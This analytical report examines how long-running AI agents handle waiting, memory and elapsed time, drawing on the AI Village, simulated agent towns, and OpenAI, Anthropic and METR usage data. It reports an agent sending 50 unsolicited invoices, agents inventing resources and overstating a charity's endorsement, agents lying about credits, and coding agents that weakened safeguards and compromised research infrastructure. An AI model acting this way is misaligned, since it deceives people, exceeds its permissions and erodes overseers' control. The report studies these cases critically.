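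Other agents in the same experiment were too impatient. One, running on Qwen 3.8, offered to check computer code for a fee and sent so much email that it reached its provider's limit. It bought a second email service and used it until it was temporarily blocked there too. Then it found that the payment company Stripe would email invoices for it, and sent 50, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales technique. The experimenters stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

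## Open-ended experiments lasting weeks

The AI Village has run some agents for more than a year, whereas the tests that had several agents start real businesses ended after about three days. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started the project in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and all share a group chat. The staff set a goal, such as raising money for charity or organising an event, and the agents usually pursue it for one to three weeks. The project had 27 agents when Kozobarich described it in 2026 in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

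The Village is closer to fieldwork than to a controlled experiment. The staff add models, change the goals and lengthen the working day during the run, and until August 2025 viewers could write in the chat. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the results existence proofs, because another run might have gone quite differently.

### Calendar days and agent hours

The agents work only on weekdays, and at first worked two hours a day. AI Digest's project timeline lists the dates of the next two increases in hours, and a later AI Village FAQ lists the current hours as 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

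| From | Hours per weekday | Share of the week | Overnight gap | Weekend gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2 | 6% | 22 hours | 70 hours |
| 18 July 2025 | 3 | 9% | 21 hours | 69 hours |
| 22 October 2025 | 4 | 12% | 20 hours | 68 hours |
| Mid-2026 | 8 | 24% | 16 hours | 64 hours |

For 33 days, or 792 hours, from 16 May to 18 June 2025, the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The Village was open for two hours on each of 24 weekdays, which gives the 48 "agent hours" in the timeline. The calendar time was therefore 16.5 times the agents' running time. A person working eight hours a day would work 48 hours in six days. The agents probably worked for less than 48 hours, since an agent can sit idle while the Village is open.

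Longer working days have narrowed the gap between calendar time and running time. According to AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that agent, one of the oldest, joined on 24 April 2025 and had run for 2,038 hours by late November 2026. About 577 calendar days had passed, 6.8 times its running time. An early agent that "spent two weeks" on something ran for about 20 hours, compared with 80 hours over two weeks in late 2026.

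### What the agents keep overnight

Each morning, an agent depends on the prompt its harness supplies. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the prompt contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's own notes, and the latest messages and actions. The agent's files and online accounts also persist overnight. If it notices that something is missing, it can query another model that reads the old chat logs.

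After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down anything worth remembering, adds this to the agent's notes, and starts a new session without the old history. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them. Gemini 2.5 Pro has averaged 176 computer actions an hour, so it would start a new session about every 14 minutes, or 35 times in an eight-hour day. The night adds only one more break, so an agent has far more chances to lose information during the workday than overnight.

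Shortening the notes can also distort them. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traces one case through an agent's old memory files. Gemini 3.1 Pro had listed threads to avoid on a social site for AI systems because the agents there kept repeating themselves. When it later condensed its notes, it kept the rule but replaced this sensible reason with a strange one, the danger of "context collapse within the simulation".

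Kozobarich describes a more harmful case. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automatic, rejection. They recorded it as evidence that the site was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer used the site to check more than 100 million people. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this, because the agents made up the details. But once they had recorded the rejection as an endorsement in their notes, an agent starting a new session had little reason to doubt it.

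### Early and late models in 2025

Tekofsky's review of 2025 covers 16 goals and 19 models. OpenAI's o3 regularly left its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* says this went on for weeks and mentions one spreadsheet with 856 rows. o3 also invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents lost more than eight hours because they believed it existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped and published a plea for help, but it was only clicking in the wrong places.

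Their successors were steadier. GPT-5.2 did not abandon its goals to work on spreadsheets or invent resources, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. But Tekofsky found that the late-2025 agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks.

The improvement is probably real, but the comparison is uneven. o3 joined in April and GPT-5.2 only after mid-November, so the review covers at most seven weeks of GPT-5.2's behaviour. The goals and working hours had also changed by then.

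The Village also had only one agent per model, each with its own accumulated notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes recorded repeated interface errors, so it treated the next misclick as a bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit. Running several copies, each starting with empty notes, would test this.

### Four ways to stop making progress

An agent that works hard on something other than its goal has lost that goal. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes the Village in November 2025, when the goal was to start a blog and join the discussion among bloggers. The agents started their blogs, but then spent most of their time trying to repair an automated software process left over from an October goal. o3 had been working on it and drew the others in. Neither o3 nor GPT-5 published anything after the first day. If the prompt already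 contained the goal reminder that Binksmith describes, the agents pursued another goal even though they could read the assigned one at every step. Agents in YC-Bench likewise broke rules that were in their prompts.

Repeating finished work suggests a gap in the agent's records. On 27 November, Claude Opus 4.5 answered some readers' comments a second time because it didn't realise it had already answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for another of these comments on the wrong blog and said the comment didn't exist. Opus believed this, misread the comments page and answered that comment again, 34 minutes after its first answer. Because so little time had passed, the start of a new session is a likelier cause than the passage of time.

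An agent gives up if it stops while it could still make progress. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5, after running into technical faults, repeatedly wrote that it would do better and then stopped 80 minutes early. The staff eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

Other agents invent tasks to fill the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile lists five sessions within an hour on 21 November 2026, all named "Proactive MR review" (an MR, or merge request, is a proposed change to shared code). According to a model-written summary on the same page, Gemini was reviewing changes that nobody had assigned to it, and GPT-6 Astra repeatedly ordered it to stop. The session list confirms the repeated reviews but doesn't show whether anyone had asked for them.

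A harness has to distinguish these failures because they need different remedies. A list of answered comments would prevent duplicate replies but wouldn't help an agent that had strayed from its goal. A reminder to keep working helps an agent that has given up, but it could lead an agent with nothing useful to do to invent more tasks. That agent should be able to sleep until something happens.

### Waiting for donors, volunteers and replies

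In spring 2026, the agents repeated their first fundraiser, which had brought in about $2,000 in 2025. This time they raised $510, according to Tekofsky. The campaign's page, AI Village (2026), shows $505 towards a target of $5,000. Donors decide when to give, so the agents went long periods without donations.

The agents filled these periods in different ways. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid getting new work. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. Most of the promotion went to other AI systems, which were unlikely to donate. Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days, posted on agents' message boards and then waited.

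Kimi's waiting probably did the least harm, but it was still idleness, because the agents could have done more to reach human donors, even though they faced restrictions, including rules against contacting people without being asked. The low fundraising total is weak evidence that they handled waiting badly. Tekofsky attributes it mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers could no longer join the chat and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer new.

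In Davis's chat logs, Sonnet 4.5 announced at 10:41 on 27 November 2025 that it was waiting for replies to some emails and would use the time to answer a reader's comment. It then failed to find the comment, which was on Opus's blog. Using the wait for other work was sensible, but Sonnet had confused another agent's task with its own, and the false alarm led Opus to answer the comment twice.

For many other episodes, the most convenient account is a summary written by a Claude model, which AI Digest marks as possibly inaccurate. The timeline's summary of the October 2025 poverty goal says that more than 50 emails to charities brought no responses, but Kozobarich describes the rejection from Heifer. In June 2026, other agents took nine minutes to talk Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief that an adversary was interfering with its computer. Gemini's profile, also written by a model, says the change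 didn't last long, but the staff's account, AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, reports that the correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later. Both could be right, since the profile dates from months afterwards. The staff also found that Gemini accepted goals again but was no better at achieving them, and now blamed bugs.

AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes a case from February 2026 in which agents asked for human helpers in New York and San Francisco, and nobody responded for several days. Meanwhile, the agents built sign-up systems, safety protocols and templates for recording results. San Francisco's parks department then replied that it needed three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed that cleanup and concentrated on New York. The goal ran for only five days, or 20 agent hours, so even an agent with perfect memory could not have waited out the notice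 period.

Another summary by AI Digest quotes a farewell report by the agent DeepSeek-V3.2, which had written programs to act within five seconds of GPT-5 posting a particular link. GPT-5 never posted it. The programs needed a deadline, after which the agent would ask GPT-5 what had happened.

Taking notes can also slow the Village agents' reactions. According to a model-written account by AI Digest (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to a human host's cue at a live event in June 2026 because it was updating its notes. Kimi K2.6 missed a cue for the same reason and wrote afterwards that it should never update its notes during a live slot.

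### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days in *Emergence World*. The paper calls the days real-time in one passage and simulated in another. The clock apparently didn't skip ahead, because the towns kept New York time and used live weather and news, and the logs run day by day from late March to mid-April.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote. Agents can also propose laws. They can punch each other, steal credits or set fire to buildings, although the rules forbid all three. The towns differed only in their underlying models. The crime counts for the single-model towns come from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026).

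| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | Little before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, over after seven days | 2 | None |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | The most votes, with many against |

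Akkil and colleagues found that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, which they call normative drift. To measure it, they calculated the percentage of each model's actions that broke explicit rules, both in a town of only that model's agents and in the mixed town. Grok's rate was 4.6% in its own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's was 5.3% and 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's was 0.4% and 0.5%, and Claude's was zero and 0.04%.

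These figures compare two towns, so they don't measure drift over time. An agent that behaved the same way throughout could still produce them. Grok's lower rate may also reflect the roles its agents had. In the mixed town, they filled only three of the ten roles, and the one that called for "physical confrontations" went to a Gemini agent.

Claude's increase comes from three actions out of 8,168, all by an agent called Kade. On day 10, after another agent had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened that agent and stole from it twice. This looks like retaliation for the fires rather than a gradual decline in rule-following.

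The all-Claude town shows a clearer change over time. A model that searched the logs for rule-breaking found none there in the first nine days and 29 cases afterwards. The researchers checked these against the record of credits and confirmed that 18 were lies, in which agents begged for credits and claimed to have none while holding some. The other 11 were part of experiments that the agents had announced. All 29 came from about six episodes, so the pattern could be due to chance, but a one-week test would have missed it. Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns' outcomes were visible within the first week, which is true of violent crime and theft but not of the lying in this town.

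### Chance, models and rules

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report figures from only one run of each. They say the general outcome was the same every time, and they make no statistical claims about the models.

A single run per model can't show whether an outcome reflects the model's tendencies or chance. Suppose every town had a 50% chance of collapse, whatever its model. Five towns would then end in a mixture of survival and collapse 94% of the time, so a mixture isn't enough to show that the models differ. The ten agents in each town don't provide ten independent samples, because they affect one another. In the Grok town, the first punch brought an immediate punch in return, and thefts and threats followed within 90 minutes. The town might have developed differently if the first hour had been quieter.

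The unpublished runs could be much stronger evidence. For example, each of the four single-model towns might have been run three times and ended the same way each time. If every run had a 50% chance of collapse, that much agreement would occur only 0.4% of the time. Readers need the number of runs and the outcome of each to make this calculation.

Repeating the experiment would still not show how much the rules contributed to the results. The prompt lists punching among the ways to gain influence, then adds that violence is criminal. It also states that agents lose energy and influence faster if they only talk and observe. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they neglected their own survival, which may be a stable weakness of that model. But doing nothing for three days could kill an agent in this town, while it would be correct behavior for an agent waiting for a spare part. Researchers could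 separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules by running each model several times with and without the loss of energy.

### Evidence about waiting

Neither project varied the length of waits or the memory system on its own. The Village came closest, running a second Opus 4.5 agent for four months in a harness based on Claude Code. Binksmith reports that the staff noticed no major difference in competence. This is some evidence that the Village's harness is not unusually poor, but the staff did not count how often each agent forgot or repeated something.

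The Village shows that an agent can resume work after hundreds of nights, and that both a false belief and its correction can last for days in the agent's notes. It shows little about how quickly agents react over long waits, because a reader's message that arrives just after closing on Friday has to wait 64 hours for the agents to return, however quickly they would respond. Binksmith adds that the agents often don't read or act on incoming email.

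AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts, which would allow a better test. Researchers could count repeated work and forgotten commitments in the first hour after a weekend, after an ordinary night, and after a new session in the middle of the day. The memory system is nearly the same in all three cases, but the wait is 64 hours, 16 hours or almost nothing. If the errors were equally common after all three, note-taking would be a more likely cause than the wait. The staff usually set a new goal on Monday, so the weekend comparison would need goals that continued into a second week. To test the memory system as well, the staff would have to run several copies of one agent on the same goal, with different rules for writing and shortening their notes.

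## Training runs and records of agents in use

The AI Village closes every evening, but a training run continues overnight, so an agent monitoring one may have to deal with a fault at any hour. Researchers already give this work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of coding agents, lists monitoring runs among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

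### A 20-hour run with an hour of work

The times in this example are invented. The run needs 20 hours of computing and one hour of the agent's effort.

| Stage | Effort | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 min | Checks the data and settings and tries a few steps of training |
| Early checks | 10 min | Confirms that the loss is falling and that the first checkpoint opens |
| Quiet stretch | 10 min | Reads an occasional status report |
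| Odd reading | 5 min | Decides whether a jump in the loss needs action |
| Final evaluation | 15 min | Tests the finished model on problems it did not train on |

The loss measures the model's errors and should fall during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run from which the program can restart. The launch and the evaluation are not included in the 20 hours, so the elapsed time is 20 hours 35 minutes.

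Suppose the program crashes six hours into the run, 30 minutes after its last checkpoint. The agent needs five minutes to restart it, and the program then repeats the lost 30 minutes of training.

| | Agent notices after 10 minutes | Agent notices after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Processors stand idle | 10 min | 8 h |
| Restart | 5 min | 5 min |
| Repeated training | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total delay | 45 min | 8 h 35 min |
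| Cost at $128 an hour for the processors | $96 | $1,099 |

The agent does the same five minutes of extra work in both cases, so a record of effort alone would not show the difference.

A crash is fairly easy to catch, because an event trigger can fire when the program stops. A fault that ruins the model while the program keeps running is harder to catch. An agent that notices such a fault after 10 minutes can return to the last good checkpoint, losing the same 45 minutes. If it notices only after eight hours, there may be no good checkpoint left. For example, if the program saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps only the latest four, all four will contain the fault, and the agent will have to start from the beginning, which sets the run back by 14 hours 5 minutes.

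A plain script can watch the loss and wake the agent when the loss jumps, so the model doesn't have to poll all night. The agent then has to decide whether to restart at once or wait 10 minutes for another reading. Restarting takes 35 minutes, which is wasted if the jump was harmless. Waiting delays the restart by 10 minutes if the fault is real and loses no time if it isn't. If the second reading settles the question, waiting wastes less time on average unless the chance of a real fault is above 35/45, or about 78%.

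The agent may also need permission to act. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If the engineer is asleep and takes eight hours to answer, noticing the fault within 10 minutes saves almost no time. The engineer could approve restarts from a checkpoint in advance but keep control of other changes. One reason for such caution is OpenAI's report in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

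Some interruptions to training leave nothing to repair. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, after further restrictions on its Astra model, the processors allocated to Astra-class work in the affected training fell by 59.2% in a week. The blocked work had to wait, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

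### What OpenAI's 79% measures

OpenAI published a second report with the same main title in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Tasks | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
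| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
| Any task that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October (March) | 46% (23%) |
| Any task that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October (March) | 35% (13%) |

The first two rows group tasks by type and the last two by length. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, so the gap between 79% and 46% doesn't show that monitoring is easier than other work of the same length. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.8 hours. At METR's average slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks of that length should succeed on 79% of tasks that take a person half an hour. OpenAI's two length bands imply a gentler slope of about 0.46, at which the 79% tasks would take a person 18 minutes.

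The meaning of the result therefore depends on whether waiting counts. A 79% success rate would be remarkable on 20-hour tasks, but on tasks with half an hour of work it is roughly what one would expect from the other figures. EconoTimes describes the bands as estimates of human effort, which suggests that the 20-hour run above would count as one hour. OpenAI's September report refers to the estimated time a person would take to complete the task, which may or may not include the hours of training.

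OpenAI based its September figures on tasks that its researchers had given to agents, whereas METR sets every agent the same tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person, and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its trend graph left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison by length used an updated method, so these details may not all apply to it.

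Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate for monitoring tasks, because a session may end while the training run is still going. If 100 monitoring tasks had 60 successes, 16 failures and 24 uncertain outcomes, the reported rate would be 60 out of 76, or 79%. The true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 84%, depending on how the 24 turned out.

A single success rate also combines two abilities, catching faults and leaving healthy runs alone. If 79% of runs were healthy, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 79% of the time without catching any faults. To judge how well an agent monitors training runs, researchers would need its success rate on the runs that went wrong and the time it took to notice each fault.

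Agents also wait for people to intervene. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report had needed at least one intervention. A researcher might need only two minutes to intervene but do so three hours after the agent got stuck.

### How agents use the hours of training

A success rate doesn't show what an agent did while it waited. *PostTrainBench* is well suited to studying this, because its agents improve a language model by training it further. *AgentTime* planned 18 runs in which three agents were asked to work on two *PostTrainBench* tasks for between 2 and 30 hours.

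Fable 5.1's within-task slope was 0.77 across five benchmarks of open-ended work, including PostTrainBench, and 0.16 across the other 13. If a request grows from 2 hours to 30, the run becomes about eight times as long at a slope of 0.77, but only one and a half times as long at 0.16. The 0.77 is an average across the five benchmarks, so it may not hold for training tasks alone.

Running time still doesn't show whether an agent used its waits well. An agent might have 24 hours to run two-hour training jobs that each need an hour of preparation. In that time it finishes eight jobs if it waits for each one to end before preparing the next, and 11 if it prepares the next job while the current one runs.

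The second agent may not be better, because it has to prepare each job before it knows the result of the last one. Some of its 11 experiments may test ideas that the latest result has ruled out. A log would need to record what each experiment was for, as well as when the agent slept, checked the job or prepared another.

OpenAI has a cruder measure of this kind, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of coding agents also increased, but OpenAI's computing capacity grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even if agents had done nothing during the runs.

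### What a recorded runtime includes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on millions of interactions. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It has since fallen somewhat, and Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

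Anthropic measured elapsed time, so a turn includes the time that tools take to run. It should also include queues and sleep commands, provided the agent hasn't ended its turn. The wait after the agent asks a question falls outside the turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the clock runs during that wait. If it does, a user who takes 40 minutes to approve an action turns five minutes of work into a 45-minute turn. Such waits would become rarer with experience, since new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%.

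The harness can change the result even more. If an agent ordered the spare part and held one call open until the delivery, the task would be a single turn of 72.5 hours. With an event trigger, the same task would be two turns of 10 and 20 minutes. The second design is better for waiting, but it would make the agent look less persistent in a table of turn lengths.

Turn lengths are therefore weak evidence about tasks that mostly involve waiting. Anthropic's percentiles also cover only interactive sessions, and they don't show how long the longest turns last. About a thousand of every million turns would exceed 45 minutes, but the percentile would be the same whether they exceeded it by a minute or by a day.

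Anthropic found signs of monitoring work in a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own agents. One group of calls checked the health of computer systems at regular intervals, and another watched email and alerted staff to urgent messages. Both scored high for autonomy, at 8.0 and 7.5 on a ten-point scale. But Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from these customers into sessions, so an agent that wakes every hour for a month to check a server appears as hundreds of separate actions rather than one month-long task.

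Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of company data from Claude Code, defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions between two human inputs. If an agent finishes at 17:00 and the user replies at 9:00 the next day, measuring the turn up to the reply rather than the agent's last action adds 16 hours.

The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's November study, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is 45.6 hours, more than a single agent could run in a day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The average could come from four agents running for 11.4 hours each, or from 46 agents running for about an hour each.

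OpenAI's September report gives a similar ratio for mid-August, 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each workday of human labour. Effort here means running time, and it is unclear whether that includes time an agent spends asleep or waiting on a blocked call. If it does, four agents that each hold a call open during a ten-hour training run add five workdays to the total while doing almost nothing.

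| Figure | Tools running | Queues and sleep | Waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: turn length | Included | Included until the agent stops | Excluded after a question, unclear for approvals |
| Jellyfish Research: turn length | Probably included | Probably included | Depends on where the turn ends |
| The Rundown AI: OpenAI's agent workdays | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *AgentTime*: running time | Included | Included | No person takes part |

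Developers' claims about days of work need the same care. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like METR's horizons, this estimate refers to human time, and the system might need a few hours or a week. A later study by Anthropic found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. This figure counts the time people spend with the tool, and each hour could include dozens of short turns or a single long one.

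Even an accurate record of a two-day run may show only that the agent was given two days, as in the tests with requested times. *AgentTime* also cites a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An agent that knows its cutoff can fit its activity to the time available.

### A day of runs and two weeks of evaluation

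METR's own evaluations show how running time can differ from calendar time. To measure a model's time horizon, METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these take about a day, because many run at once. If the runs averaged an hour each, that day would include nearly 42 days of agent time. In practice, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's staff first have to connect the new model, which may involve dealing with access controls if it is unreleased or finding a suitable provider if it is open. They then choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They often have to restart some of the main runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Once the results are in, they look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and several people review the suspicious ones. They also check that the model had enough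 tokens.

The one-day figure covers only the runs, while the longer one covers the whole evaluation. Much of the difference is skilled work by people rather than waiting, but METR doesn't give a breakdown. A faster agent would still help little, as with the spare part. An agent ten times as fast would shorten a ten-day evaluation with one day of runs to 9.1 days. Software that recovered from a crash overnight might save more time.

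### Why usage records can mislead

Users, not researchers, choose the tasks that appear in usage records. They tend to delegate what they expect an agent to finish, and they learn from its failures. OpenAI cautions that a change in delegation may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. A hypothetical example shows how it could explain all of it. Suppose agents consistently succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 22% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though no agent has improved.

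That extreme case is unlikely, since models improved over those months and success also rose in the four-to-eight-hour band. But a shift towards monitoring could easily contribute. If researchers noticed that agents were good at watching training runs and gave them more of that work, the average success rate and running time might both rise.

Runs also end for reasons that distort their length. An agent that fails at the first login leaves a short record, while one that gets stuck in a loop can leave a very long one. Users stop some long runs early. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns and new users about 5%, so the same agent would produce different records with different users.

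Turns are also shorter because the agent itself stops. Claude Code made 35% of these stops to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% because it needed a password or some other form of access. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A hard task that takes a day may therefore appear in the records as several short turns, with the waits between them unmeasured.

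Slow tools lengthen an agent's turn without changing the work or the result. If an agent makes ten changes to a program, thinks for a minute about each, and runs the tests after every change, the turn lasts 20 minutes when the tests take one minute and an hour when they take five. A slow model also adds time. Anthropic offers a fast mode of Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes. METR declines to publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up.
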